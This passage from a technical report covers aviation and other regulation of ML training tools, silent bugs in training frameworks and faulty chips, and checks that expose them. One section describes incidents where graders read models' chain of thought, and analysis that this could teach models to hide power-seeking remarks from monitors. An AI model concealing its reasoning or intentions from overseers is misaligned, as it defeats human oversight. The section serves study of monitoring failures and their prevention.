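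In practice, developers have to use the tolerance to settle such cases. Suppose the runway team allows each runway corner to move by half a pixel. A fixed-point version that stays within this limit on every test image counts as an implementation detail. If it moves a corner by three pixels on one foggy image, the change goes back to the learning stage. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the tolerance, which EASA lets the applicant choose.

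For each conversion or optimization step, the applicant also has to identify the tools and hardware involved and validate any assumptions about them. In these objectives, EASA relies on output verification and does not ask for qualification of the converter or the ML compiler. The applicant lists the properties the conversion should preserve, checks that the converted model still has them, then repeats the evaluation on the test set and explains any difference in the scores. EASA expects the property check to need special methods, such as formal (mathematical) ones. EASA's approach is more demanding than that of Durand and colleagues, who relied mainly on the converted network's scores.

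Applicants must also assess any differences between the computers used for training and those used to verify the finished model, including differences in mathematical libraries. They can skip this assessment if they verify all the model's properties on the target computer. This option is attractive because it replaces an analysis of two largely proprietary software stacks with tests on one. The tests can be slow because they must cover stability under sensor noise and robustness in snow or fog, as well as the average score.

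EASA points to existing guidance for onboard software, including AMC 20-115D, and for onboard hardware. But it says the hardware guidance is insufficient for graphics processors and other AI accelerators, and concludes that they need their own. Tasks on these chips can interfere with one another in very complex ways, and their execution order can vary. This is hard to reconcile with the ED-324 committee's plan to treat the accelerators as random hardware, because timing problems between tasks come from the design.

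### Changing a tool, or buying the model

Suppose the team wants to retrain the runway detector with a newer release of PyTorch after the aircraft is certified. EASA calls this a change of development environment. The team keeps its credit for collecting, preparing and labelling the data, but all the objectives for training, testing and converting the model and verifying it on board apply again. Moving the trained network to a new onboard computer takes less work, because the evidence about training remains valid and the team mainly repeats the implementation work. Applicants therefore have a strong incentive to freeze their training tools for years, even when newer versions fix bugs.

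For a bought or downloaded model, EASA allows the applicant to rely on the supplier's documentation for the objective on the training environment. If the documentation is insufficient, the applicant has to meet the objective itself. It's hard to see how an airline supplier could later qualify an environment that another company used and may since have dismantled. An applicant that further trains a pre-trained network on its own images has to meet all the learning objectives.

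The concept paper does not link these objectives to aviation's tool qualification levels (TQLs). EASA announced that, for domains without software assurance guidance, the next issue would refer to DO-330 and a future issue would include a tailored table of qualification levels.

### From guidance to rules in aviation

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The announcement mentions reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), symbolic AI (reasoning with explicit rules) and advanced automation without a person present, but not tool qualification. This is the last concept paper planned in EASA's current roadmap.

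EASA is writing its AI rules under task RMT.0742, whose terms of reference cover aircraft designers, operators, air traffic services, maintenance organisations and training organisations. In November 2025 it published the task's first product, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal is not binding. Comments closed in March 2026, and the industry was still waiting for EASA's responses in September, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is meant to add the framework to the rules for each part of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave 2026 as the expected date, but the proposal had not appeared when Ryan's article was published.

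Public comment on the first proposal has mostly been about subjects other than tools. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a flight school's head of training summed up its focus as the scope of AI techniques, the classification of systems, their operating conditions, risk assessment and human-centred design. In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, calls "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. If EASA took that view, Durand and colleagues would find it harder to treat their network as a black box and play down the records of its training.

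EASA's September 2026 discussion paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, which has no legal force, raises a possible exemption from qualification for tools whose outputs someone fully and independently verifies. It also suggests that each domain apply its own risk-based filter to decide which tools need qualification. The exemption would suit converters and ML compilers well, since a team can compare the network before and after the tool runs. But the passage concerns only AI-based tools, so citing it to support using an unqualified PyTorch extends it by analogy. The DO-178C rule on unverified output is stronger support.

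Developers therefore know the objectives but have little official advice on how to meet them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also notes that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for achieving EASA's objectives.

The FAA has been less specific. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), a strategy paper, sets no objectives for training frameworks or converters. It favours introducing AI step by step, starting where the risk is lower, and building on industry consensus standards. It also distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from models that keep learning in service. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report in the US transport library, evaluates verification methods and describes continuing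 uncertainty about how to certify these systems, but it is not FAA policy. An American applicant today would probably start from AC 20-115D and DO-330 and agree the rest with the FAA project by project.

### Cars and industrial equipment

ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles, appeared in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a kind of document that ISO issues before there is enough agreement for a full standard. It is voluntary and has a separate clause on confidence in AI development frameworks and the software tools that developers use to build models, which adopts ISO 26262's approach to rating tools.

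The clause makes it harder for a carmaker to argue that a training framework is not a tool. A rating of TD1, the best for error detection, is still no easier to defend for the framework that trained the lane network.

ISO/IEC 22440, on functional safety and AI systems, is the relevant text for industrial equipment. ELISA still listed it as a draft in June 2026 and cited its appendix on AI tools under "AI-based tooling", which suggests that the appendix covers tools that contain a model. An earlier technical report on the same subject, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), supports this reading by distinguishing AI that runs inside a safety-related system from AI that engineers use only while developing one. The maker of a camera that stops a machine therefore probably can't rely on the appendix for help with PyTorch, and would have to use the T3 requirements of IEC 61508 instead.

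### General law

The EU AI Act is binding law, but most of it does not apply directly to products under the aviation and vehicle approval rules. Instead, the EU has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for those sectors, which is why EASA's proposal follows the Act's structure. The Act applies directly to other high-risk systems, such as a neural network that is a safety component in running an electricity grid.

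The provider of such a system must keep technical documentation. Under Annex IV, the documentation must describe any pre-trained systems or third-party tools used in development and how the provider used, integrated or modified them. It must also cover the computing resources for training and testing, the relevant software and firmware versions, and the hardware on which the system is meant to run. Article 15 requires protection against attackers who poison the training data or the pre-trained components. The Act has no equivalent of a TQL, and an accurate description of an unqualified toolchain would satisfy Annex IV.

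Article 25 goes a little further by requiring companies that supply tools, services or components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. One of the Act's recitals lists model training and testing among the purposes of such tools. Suppliers of tools published under a free and open-source licence, such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and ONNX, are exempt. The grid operator's AI supplier could therefore ask NVIDIA for information about cuDNN, which is proprietary, but Article 25 doesn't require the developers of the open-source framework that runs on top of it to provide any.

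These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European standards bodies are writing harmonised standards, and a provider that follows them is presumed to conform. The draft on quality management, prEN 18286, went to public enquiry in October 2025. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to document, among other things, the training process and the computing power it used.

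In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) separates software inside a medical device from software used to make it. *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023) covers software inside the device. A manufacturer that builds a purchased inference engine into a scanner should explain what the engine does, how it knows that the engine works and how it will control versions. For riskier devices, it should also show that the supplier's development methods were adequate. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe how they trained the model, including any pre-trained models they used. Both documents are recommendations, but the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of internet-capable devices to supply a list of each device's software components. A training framework that never enters the device does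 not belong on that list.

Section 1513 of the US defence act for fiscal 2026 directs the Department of Defense to draw up a framework of cyber and physical security practices for the AI it acquires. The framework is to cover supply-chain risks such as poisoned data and counterfeit parts, as well as tampering and theft. The protected technology includes model weights and the software and data used to develop them. The section binds the department, and contractors become bound as the department writes the framework into its procurement rules. The section does not cover unintentional faults, such as miscompilations.

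### Developers of frontier models

The laws on the most capable general-purpose models also concentrate on security. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, and how they use outside assessors. It does not require an outside audit. Protecting weights concerns the training infrastructure, but a developer could comply without testing a compiler or checking its chips for wrong results.

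In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor of internal controls might well look at who can alter training code. The reported terms don't mention the correctness of the toolchain, even though Nvidia makes most of the chips and libraries.

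OpenAI's call in the same month for safety cases (assurance cases about safety) before large training runs could have wider consequences. A developer that has to write a safety case before training cannot support it with tests of the finished model, so it cannot use the argument that has let aviation applicants avoid qualifying their training frameworks. It would have to rely on evidence about the process, such as tests of the training software, monitoring of the chips and control over who can change the run. However, the proposal is not binding, and a safety case could still focus on the model's likely capabilities and include little about the tools.

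### The instruments side by side

| Instrument | Force and status in October 2026 | Training environment and tools | Conversion and target hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft industry standard, due 31 December 2026 | Objectives for the learning process, up to DAL C | Existing standards remain; graphics chips count as random hardware |
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 2 | Non-binding guidance (2024) | Identify the environment and qualify it according to the credit sought | Identify the tools, check preserved properties, test the converted model; guidance on graphics chips still to come |
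| EASA Proposed Issue 3 | Proposal; comments closed in August 2026 | Extends the guidance to more AI techniques | No change announced |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; comments closed in March 2026 | General specifications on AI trustworthiness | Rules for each domain to follow in a second proposal |
| EASA's paper for Asia-Pacific regulators | Discussion paper | AI-based tools may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs | Not addressed |
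| FAA roadmap | Strategy paper (2024) | No specific objectives; builds on industry standards | No specific objectives |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary, published in 2024 | Clause on confidence in AI frameworks and tools | Same clause where the tools serve model development |
| ISO/IEC 22440 | Draft | Appendix on AI tools, probably meaning AI-based ones | IEC 61508 continues to apply |
| EU AI Act | Binding; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Document third-party tools; written agreements with suppliers, except for open-source tools | Document software versions and intended hardware |
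| FDA guidance | Recommendations; the component list is binding for internet-capable devices | Describe how the manufacturer trained the model | Justify and control purchased software in the device |
| US defence act, section 1513 | Binds the Department of Defense; reaches contractors through procurement rules | Security of data, weights and development software | Supply-chain security, including counterfeit parts |
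| California SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Protect unreleased weights | Not addressed |
| White House accord | Voluntary (September 2026) | Internal controls and an external auditor | Not addressed |
| OpenAI's call for safety cases | Policy proposal (September 2026) | Safety case before a large training run | Not addressed |

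## Checking the training software

EASA offers no means of compliance for qualifying a training environment, so applicants have to take their method from engineering practice. Developers of large language models have recently published much of the best evidence. Their models are far bigger than a runway detector but are trained with the same kind of software, often including PyTorch itself.

### How a fault gets into the weights

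A training step ends with a subtraction. In the simplest version, the framework replaces each weight w with

w − η·g

where g is the gradient (how fast the loss rises as w increases) and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The subtraction works just as well with a wrong g. If a bug doubles the gradient or computes it from mislabelled pictures, the weights take in the error and the next step starts from those weights. Later steps often compensate for part of the damage, so the loss keeps falling and an engineer who watches the curve sees nothing unusual.

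*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking system that Amazon uses on its own training pipelines. The researchers ran it on three training frameworks and five newly released language models, and several of the faults it found never raised an error.

One error was in the data used to train GLM-5.3-Flash, a language model. Such models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a mask selects the tokens that count towards the loss. In this case, the mask left out the token that ends a reply, so training never taught the model to stop.

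Another fault was in the optimizer, the part of the framework that turns gradients into weight changes. To save memory, the run kept its weights in a 16-bit format with about eight significant binary digits. Near 0.1, neighbouring numbers in this format are about 0.0005 apart. The learning rate was 0.000005, so a typical update was a hundred times smaller than the gap and was rounded away. In a step, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed kept their old value, yet the loss looked normal.

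Errors also arise when long runs stop and resume from checkpoints, because the framework has to restore the position in the training data, the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer's step count as well as the weights. A wrong data position makes the run skip or repeat examples. One run resumed without the step count, and its loss drifted up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run, whereas repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%.

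### How common silent bugs are

*Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) was the first systematic study of framework bugs that give wrong results without a crash. The researchers inspected 1,168 issues from TensorFlow's public bug tracker, reproduced 77 silent bugs and sorted them by how badly they could affect a user's work. They also surveyed 103 TensorFlow users, who broadly agreed that such bugs do serious harm. Wen and colleagues cite a later study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four frameworks, in which 24.3% were silent. Both studies could count only bugs that somebody had noticed, so the true share is probably higher.

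Plumbline's results support the same conclusion. Of the 61 problems it found, 32 were silent, and at least 16 of those were in runs that also passed the system's whole-run checks, which test whether a run follows its recipe and trains stably to the end. The sample is not typical, because software support for a brand-new model is likely to have the most bugs. The system's builders also counted the problems themselves, although 42 have already been fixed or reported to the software's maintainers, mostly by other people.

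Even when the loss curve reveals a fault, it does so slowly. In *TTrace*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a known silent bug alongside a correct copy, and the two loss curves took 4,000 steps, more than six hours, to differ by 3%. Compilers can also introduce silent faults during training. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that stopped the language model OLMo from converging.

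### The gradient-accumulation error

A well-documented silent fault of recent years was a wrong average in gradient accumulation. Frameworks use this technique when a chip lacks the memory to process a large batch of examples at once. They split the batch, add up the gradients of the parts and update the weights once at the end. Hugging Face's documentation page *Gradient accumulation* gives the example of four batches of 8 that stand in for one batch of 32. The result should be the same as for the large batch.

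Suppose text A has 7 tokens with an average loss of 2, and text B has 10 tokens with an average loss of 1. (The lengths come from a user's example in a PyTorch forum thread, *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*.) Processed together, they give

(7 × 2 + 10 × 1) / (7 + 10) = 24 / 17 ≈ 1.41

The faulty code averaged each text separately and then averaged the averages:

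½ × (14 / 7 + 10 / 10) = 1.5

The gradient has the same error. Each token of A counts 1/14 instead of 1/17, which is 21% too much, and each token of B counts 1/20, which is 15% too little. This makes the update's direction slightly wrong, so changing the learning rate cannot fix it. With texts of 10 and 1,000 tokens, a token in the short text would count a hundred times as much as one in the long text.

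In October 2024, *Bugs in LLM Training*, from the fine-tuning software maker Unsloth, traced the error to this denominator. Unsloth credits one researcher with noticing the problem in 2021 and another with rediscovering it that month. In its tests, the loss was always higher with accumulation than without, and the curves matched once the team removed the denominator. Unsloth also gives a proof that the faulty loss is always too high, but the proof assumes that every text has the same total loss, whatever its length. If A had an average loss of 1 and B an average loss of 2, the faulty loss would still be 1.5, which is lower than the correct value of 27/17 ≈ 1.59.

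Unsloth measured the effect on the weights by fine-tuning a small set of add-on weights both ways and calculating the distance between the results. The distance grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of accumulation steps rose. Rounding accounted for only 0.0068. Unsloth did not measure whether the models answered differently.

The error was in the training program of Transformers, one of the most widely used model libraries. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) explains that each model's default loss function averaged over the tokens it received, which is correct for a single batch. The training program reused this function when accumulating gradients over several small batches, where the average should be taken over the tokens in all the batches together. Separate tests of the loss function and the accumulation step would both have passed.

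The error affected fine-tuning on conversations of very different lengths. In pretraining, the long first phase on general text, developers often cut the text into blocks of equal length without padding, and then both formulas give the same number. Unsloth's statement that the error affected everyone's training, including pretraining, therefore looks too strong.

### Rewards computed from the wrong text

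In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader (a program or a second model) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers generally want to hide this reasoning from graders. If it affects the score, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, and the developer then loses a way of noticing bad intentions.

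In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code read the model's chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The error affected computer-use tasks, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it had plausibly affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

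*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, lists two other such incidents. A separate error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, also had its reasoning exposed, apparently because staff were unclear about whether to prevent it. Redwood adds that Anthropic's safety claims did not rely much on readable reasoning at the time, which limits what the incidents imply about how careful Anthropic is elsewhere.

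OpenAI then found the same kind of fault in its own past runs, using a new system that scans for it. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's account. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. As reassurance, OpenAI reported that the grader's access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the scores, and that a measure of how well the reasoning reveals what a model is doing stayed about constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the fault and got the same result on that measure, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

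Redwood judged that this removed about 80% of the concern the news had caused. It said the evidence could not exclude a case in which the model mentioned a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader marked it down only in those. This would affect about 15 attempts in a million (the review's figure is ten times higher), too few to move an average, but a very large training run might still teach the model to leave such remarks out. Redwood put the chance that training had suppressed such remarks at perhaps 3%.

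A reward can also do harm without any leak. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats badly specified rewards as a separate cause of reasoning that monitors cannot rely on. Anthropic screens its tasks for faulty rewards before training. The screening caught many problems but missed some, and Anthropic has not measured how effective it is.

### How much two correct runs differ

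Correct training runs don't always produce the same model, even with identical settings, so engineers can't catch faults simply by comparing finished models. A run starts from random weights and processes its data in random order, both determined by a number called the seed, and parallel chips add numbers in varying order.

*Plumbline* cites a 2020 experiment in which identical runs with fixed seeds differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 percentage points. Other measurements are smaller. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) repeated eight language-model runs with the same nominal seed, and the final loss stayed within 0.0029 of the original. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained groups of five models with 300 million weights and found that varying either the starting weights or the data order alone produced nearly the whole spread in loss. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only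 the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order did, compared with 0.0082 when both varied.

If a framework bug worsened that loss by 0.005, a developer would need about 40 runs with the bug and 40 without to detect it from final losses using a standard statistical test (5% false alarms, 80% chance of detection). *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that run-to-run variation was roughly twice the error bar people usually quote, and admitted to having reported differences too small for its measurements to resolve.

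Models with nearly the same score can still behave differently. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how often billion-weight models complied with each of 3,212 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and correlated the results between models. Models that shared one pretraining run and differed only in the order of later training examples correlated at 0.985. Models from different pretraining seeds correlated at 0.814. When the team repeated pretraining with the same seed, starting weights and data order, the correlation was only 0.844. For models of this size, fixing the seed without bitwise reproducibility did little to reproduce which jailbreaks worked.

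Comparing finished models is a weak test of training software. Checks on single steps and components detect errors much better, because engineers can compute the right answer for each one.

### Versions and single operations

Pinning versions means recording and freezing the exact release of the framework, every library, the driver and the configuration, then checking before the run that the machine has them. Wen and colleagues compare each job's installed software with the versions that the framework declares. These checks matter because mismatches are a practical source of failures. In a sample of 400 program failures on a Microsoft platform, 35% came from differences between a developer's environment and the platform's, and 27 of Plumbline's 61 problems originated in software that the framework depends on. Pinning catches accidental changes, but it preserves any bug in the pinned release.

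Engineers can then test single operations against known answers. If eight chips each hold one of the numbers 0 to 7 and the framework sums them across chips, every chip must end up with 28. For operations without a known answer, engineers can use differential testing, which compares the results of two implementations of the same computation, for example one on an ordinary processor and one on an accelerator. Agreement between the two is only limited evidence that they are correct. Wen and colleagues cite a set of 31 silent bugs found by another testing tool, and comparing processor types missed 30 of them. One likely reason is that both versions often implement the same wrong definition.

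*AdNanny* (2026), a paper on a model for advertising tasks, describes a careful check of training software. Before using its training program, the team aligned it operation by operation with a public implementation of the same DeepSeek model and compared benchmark scores. The two scored 86.62% and 87.26% on the programming benchmark HumanEval, a gap of about one of its 164 problems. This is good evidence that the program computes the model's answers correctly. It is little evidence about the gradients, which the team checked more loosely by comparing the loss curve and final score of a smaller model.

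### Gradients against finite differences

A direct test of a gradient is to nudge one weight and see what happens to the loss:

g ≈ (L(w + h) − L(w − h)) / (2h)

For example, a model might multiply its input of 3 by a weight of 2 when the right answer is 5. The loss is the squared error, (6 − 5)² = 1, and the exact gradient is 2 × 3 × (6 − 5) = 6. Raising and lowering the weight by h = 0.001 gives losses of 1.006009 and 0.994009. Their difference divided by 2h is 0.012 / 0.002 = 6, which matches the exact gradient. A backward calculation that left out the factor of 2 from differentiating the square would return 3 and fail the check.

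The nudge must be small because the loss curves, but not so small that rounding error swamps the difference between the two losses. With h = 0.000001 in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding changes this answer from 6 to about 5.7. Engineers therefore run the test in 64-bit arithmetic, and only on small pieces, since it needs two loss calculations per weight. For a larger piece, they can nudge all the weights at once in a random direction v and compare the slope with the sum of the products of matching entries in g and v.

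The method finds wrong backward formulas, including those in a team's own custom operations, but it cannot find a wrong loss. The gradient-accumulation code would pass because it computed the correct gradient of the wrong average. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) sorts silent bugs into nine categories, only one of which is wrong gradients, and calls it infeasible to define a single test that reliably catches them all.

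### Starting loss and a tiny dataset

One quick check before a long training run is to compare the starting loss with its theoretical value. An untrained classifier that spreads its guesses evenly over C classes should have a loss of ln C, so with two classes of airport sign the loss should start near 0.69. For a pretrained model, the starting loss should match that of the original model.

One case in Plumbline would have failed this check. When a framework loaded OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, it swapped the rows and columns of some weight matrices. The matrices were square, so no test of their shape failed. The run started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, which is worse than the loss of about 12.2 from guessing evenly among 200,000 tokens. The loss then fell, and the run passed the checks on whole runs.

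The other check is to train on a few examples until the network has memorised them. For the sign reader, the 13 pictures of a single training step are enough. If the loss doesn't come close to zero, something basic is broken, such as a layer that receives no gradient or labels that change between steps. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) presents TheDeepChecker, a tool that runs both checks and then monitors the full run. Memorisation is a crude test, though, because a large network can memorise 13 pictures even with one layer frozen, with every box drawn too wide, or with gradients eight times too big in one layer.

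### Replaying a segment

Replay means loading a saved checkpoint, repeating some steps and comparing the result with the original run. Wen and colleagues compare the state of every process immediately after a restart with its state when the checkpoint was saved, and require the two to match bit for bit. This check caught all five restart faults they found. Comparing the steps that follow takes more work, because engineers must either run the arithmetic in a fixed order, which can slow it down, or allow for rounding differences.

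Replay reveals lost state, wrong positions in the training data and one-off errors, including some caused by a faulty chip. It misses any bug that happens the same way in the original run and the replay. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) uses occasional replay for a different purpose, to let outsiders verify a developer's claims about a run.

### One chip against many

Large models don't fit on one chip, so frameworks split both the weights and the data. Suppose a layer needs the sum of 1,000 products. Two chips can each compute 500 and then exchange partial sums. The backward calculation needs matching exchanges, and a missing or doubled exchange makes the gradients wrong for only part of the model.

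Plumbline found a repeated gradient sum in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Eight chips each already held the complete gradient for certain weights, but the framework summed across them again, making that gradient eight times too large. The harm is hard to predict. Common optimizers divide each update by the recent size of the gradient, which cancels most of a constant factor. But developers often also cap the size of the overall gradient, and an inflated part then shrinks the updates to the other weights.

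TTrace tests for silent bugs in software that splits a model across chips. It runs one training step twice, on a single chip and on many, with identical weights and data. It reassembles the pieces from the different chips, checks that none overlap or are missing, and calculates the relative error for each layer, ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖, where A holds the single-chip values and B the reassembled ones. To decide how much error rounding can cause, it runs the single-chip version again with its inputs changed by about one rounding error. It then feeds each layer the same correct input in both versions, so that an error in one layer doesn't carry into later ones. Jiang and colleagues used TTrace to find 11 known silent bugs and 3 new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used framework for splitting models.

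Wen and colleagues compare the framework's gradients with those from a reference outside it, usually the model's public implementation run on an ordinary processor. A group of weights fails if its relative gradient error exceeds four times the measured noise. In the cases they examined, the highest error in a faultless run was 3.44 times the noise and the lowest in a faulty run was 4.35 times, so the margin is thin, and it is based on only three models. The check uses only a model's first layers for one step, and it gives no result when no independent implementation exists, as for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

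Proof goes further than testing. TrainVerify takes the single-device description of a model as its specification and proves that the plan for splitting the model across devices is mathematically equivalent to it for every input. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes TrainVerify along with Entangle, Scalify and Aerify, which check whether one computation can be rewritten step by step into the other. The paper also extends the idea to comparing implementations in different frameworks. Jiang and colleagues decided against this approach partly because tracing hand-written chip code into formulas isn't feasible, and formulas over exact numbers don't capture rounding. These proofs also don't catch errors in the specification, so a correctly split model can still be wrong.

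A different tool, TrainCheck, monitors a live run and flags steps that break rules it has derived from pipelines known to be good. According to *torchtest2* (2026), it caught 18 of 20 real silent errors within one step. Wen and colleagues object that every setting and run of a new model shares the same new code, so comparisons within one framework can miss a fault in that code.

### Reward code

The numerical checks don't cover what graders read. Redwood suggests inspecting 100 random samples of the exact text that graders receive. If reasoning leaks to graders in 8% of episodes, the chance of drawing at least one affected sample is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. If it leaks in 0.01%, the chance is about 1%. For rare leaks, Redwood proposes an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in sampled attempts and checks whether the score changes by more than its usual variation. It guessed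 that a few person-hours of work would have exposed the 8% error, and that building a process to catch such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These are an outsider's guesses, but they are believable because the test is simple.

### Choosing checks, and testing them

| Fault | Checks it would pass | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Average of averages in gradient accumulation | Finite differences, tiny dataset, replay | The same batch processed whole and in parts |
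| End-of-reply token missing from the mask | Every check that starts from the prepared tokens | Comparison with the model's official data format, row by row |
| Updates lost in 16-bit rounding | Finite differences, one chip against many | Recalculating the weight update in 64 bits |
| Step count lost at a restart | Every check on a single fresh step | Saved state against restored state |
| Rows and columns swapped on loading | Tiny dataset, replay, stable training | Starting loss, independent implementation |
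| Gradient summed twice across chips | Finite differences on one chip, replay | One chip against many |
| Grader reads the reasoning | All numerical checks | Altering the reasoning and rescoring |

A program that runs these checks could miss an error, so the usual remedy is to plant faults and see whether the program catches them. Wherever a tolerance could hide a fault, Plumbline injects that fault into a copy of the data and accepts the check only if it fails on that copy. *torchtest2* tests whole tools this way, inserting silent bugs into healthy models and recording which tools detect them. The resulting records could serve as evidence for qualifying the checker at TQL-5.

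### When to retrain

Fixing a fault in the training software does not change weights that have already been trained. Whether those weights are still usable depends on whether the training run used the faulty code, how much the fault changed the gradients, and what the assurance case claims.

A team can address the first point with pinned versions and logs. If it pretrained on blocks of equal length, for example, it can use them to show that the accumulation error never affected its run. For the second point, the team can load several checkpoints from the original run, compute a step with and without the fix, and compare the difference with ordinary rounding noise. Because small differences in single steps can add up over a long run, this evidence supports keeping the weights only when the difference is no larger than the noise.

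Whether a bug found after training forces a team to retrain depends mostly on what the safety case rests on. Durand and colleagues base their case for the runway detector on tests of the finished network, and a bug discovered later doesn't change those scores. If they had instead claimed that qualified tools faithfully turned the images into weights, the bug would invalidate that claim and they would have to retrain. The leaked reasoning is a harder case because the fault may have damaged the evidence itself. A model that has learned to leave things out of its reasoning could pass every test based on that reasoning. If a safety claim depends on such tests, the developer needs to repeat the affected training, as OpenAI did for one of its two models.

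Repeating only the last stage is much cheaper and changes the model's behavior less. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, models that shared a pretraining run behaved almost alike, while a new pretraining run changed which prompts got through, even with the same seed. A team that repeats pretraining should therefore treat the result as a new model and run all its tests again. The team should also check any models trained on the faulty model's outputs. Redwood warns that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on text from older ones, which could pass on the damaged reasoning even after the developer has fixed the grader.

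## Detecting hardware that computes wrong answers

Checks on training software rely on the chips computing correctly, and some chips don't. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error, so the software continues with the wrong number. A defective core may multiply correctly for months and fail only for certain inputs, or at a certain temperature, voltage or clock speed. Engineers can expose a hardware defect by comparing chips, because it usually affects only one, while an error in the training code or wrong code from a compiler affects every copy of the chip.

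In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) describe how some of these defects escape the factory's tests, some appear in the first weeks of use and some develop as the chip ages. A defect may hold a wire permanently at 0 or 1, or it may slow a signal slightly, so that it arrives after the circuit has stored the old value. The second kind of fault appears only under certain operating conditions, so a chip can pass a test and fail the same test later in the day.

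### Why error-correcting memory does not cover arithmetic

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores a few check bits with each block of data and checks the data against them when the chip reads the block back. This catches bits that flip in storage, but not errors made before the data is stored. If a faulty multiplier computes 6 × 7 as 58, the memory stores 58 with check bits that match, and every later comparison passes.

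ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, published two studies of faulty graphics processors (GPUs) in July 2026. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs and found that their temperatures, clock speeds and counts of memory errors caught by error-correcting code (ECC) looked no different from those of healthy GPUs. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) reports that ECC failed to detect a one-bit change to a value stored in a GPU's memory.

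Researchers have also shown that a program can deliberately flip bits in some GPUs' memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, and NVIDIA responded by advising customers to keep ECC switched on.

### From ordinary processors to AI fleets

The first large disclosures, in 2021, concerned ordinary processors. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) traced missing database rows to a defective processor and set out practices for hundreds of thousands of machines. Google's engineers described "mercurial cores", which occasionally compute wrong answers. tianpan.co's *When the Hardware Lies* (2026) lists the damage Google traced to them: corrupted encryption keys, broken database indexes and a clean-up process that deleted live data.

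Silent corruption is common enough in current AI hardware to matter to anyone who trains on thousands of chips. Meta (2025) puts it at about one fault per thousand devices, against one per million for the random bit flips that engineers used to worry about. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent corruption. Google estimated that it occurred once every week or two while training Gemini. New types of chip can introduce new problems. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), on Meta's move to AMD's GPUs, lists silent corruption among the failures that appeared only at scale.

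Lei and colleagues supply a rate that a planner can use. Their monitoring system, AEGIS, found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training, or 0.51 per million GPU-hours. A run on 10,000 GPUs for 90 days takes

10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million GPU-hours

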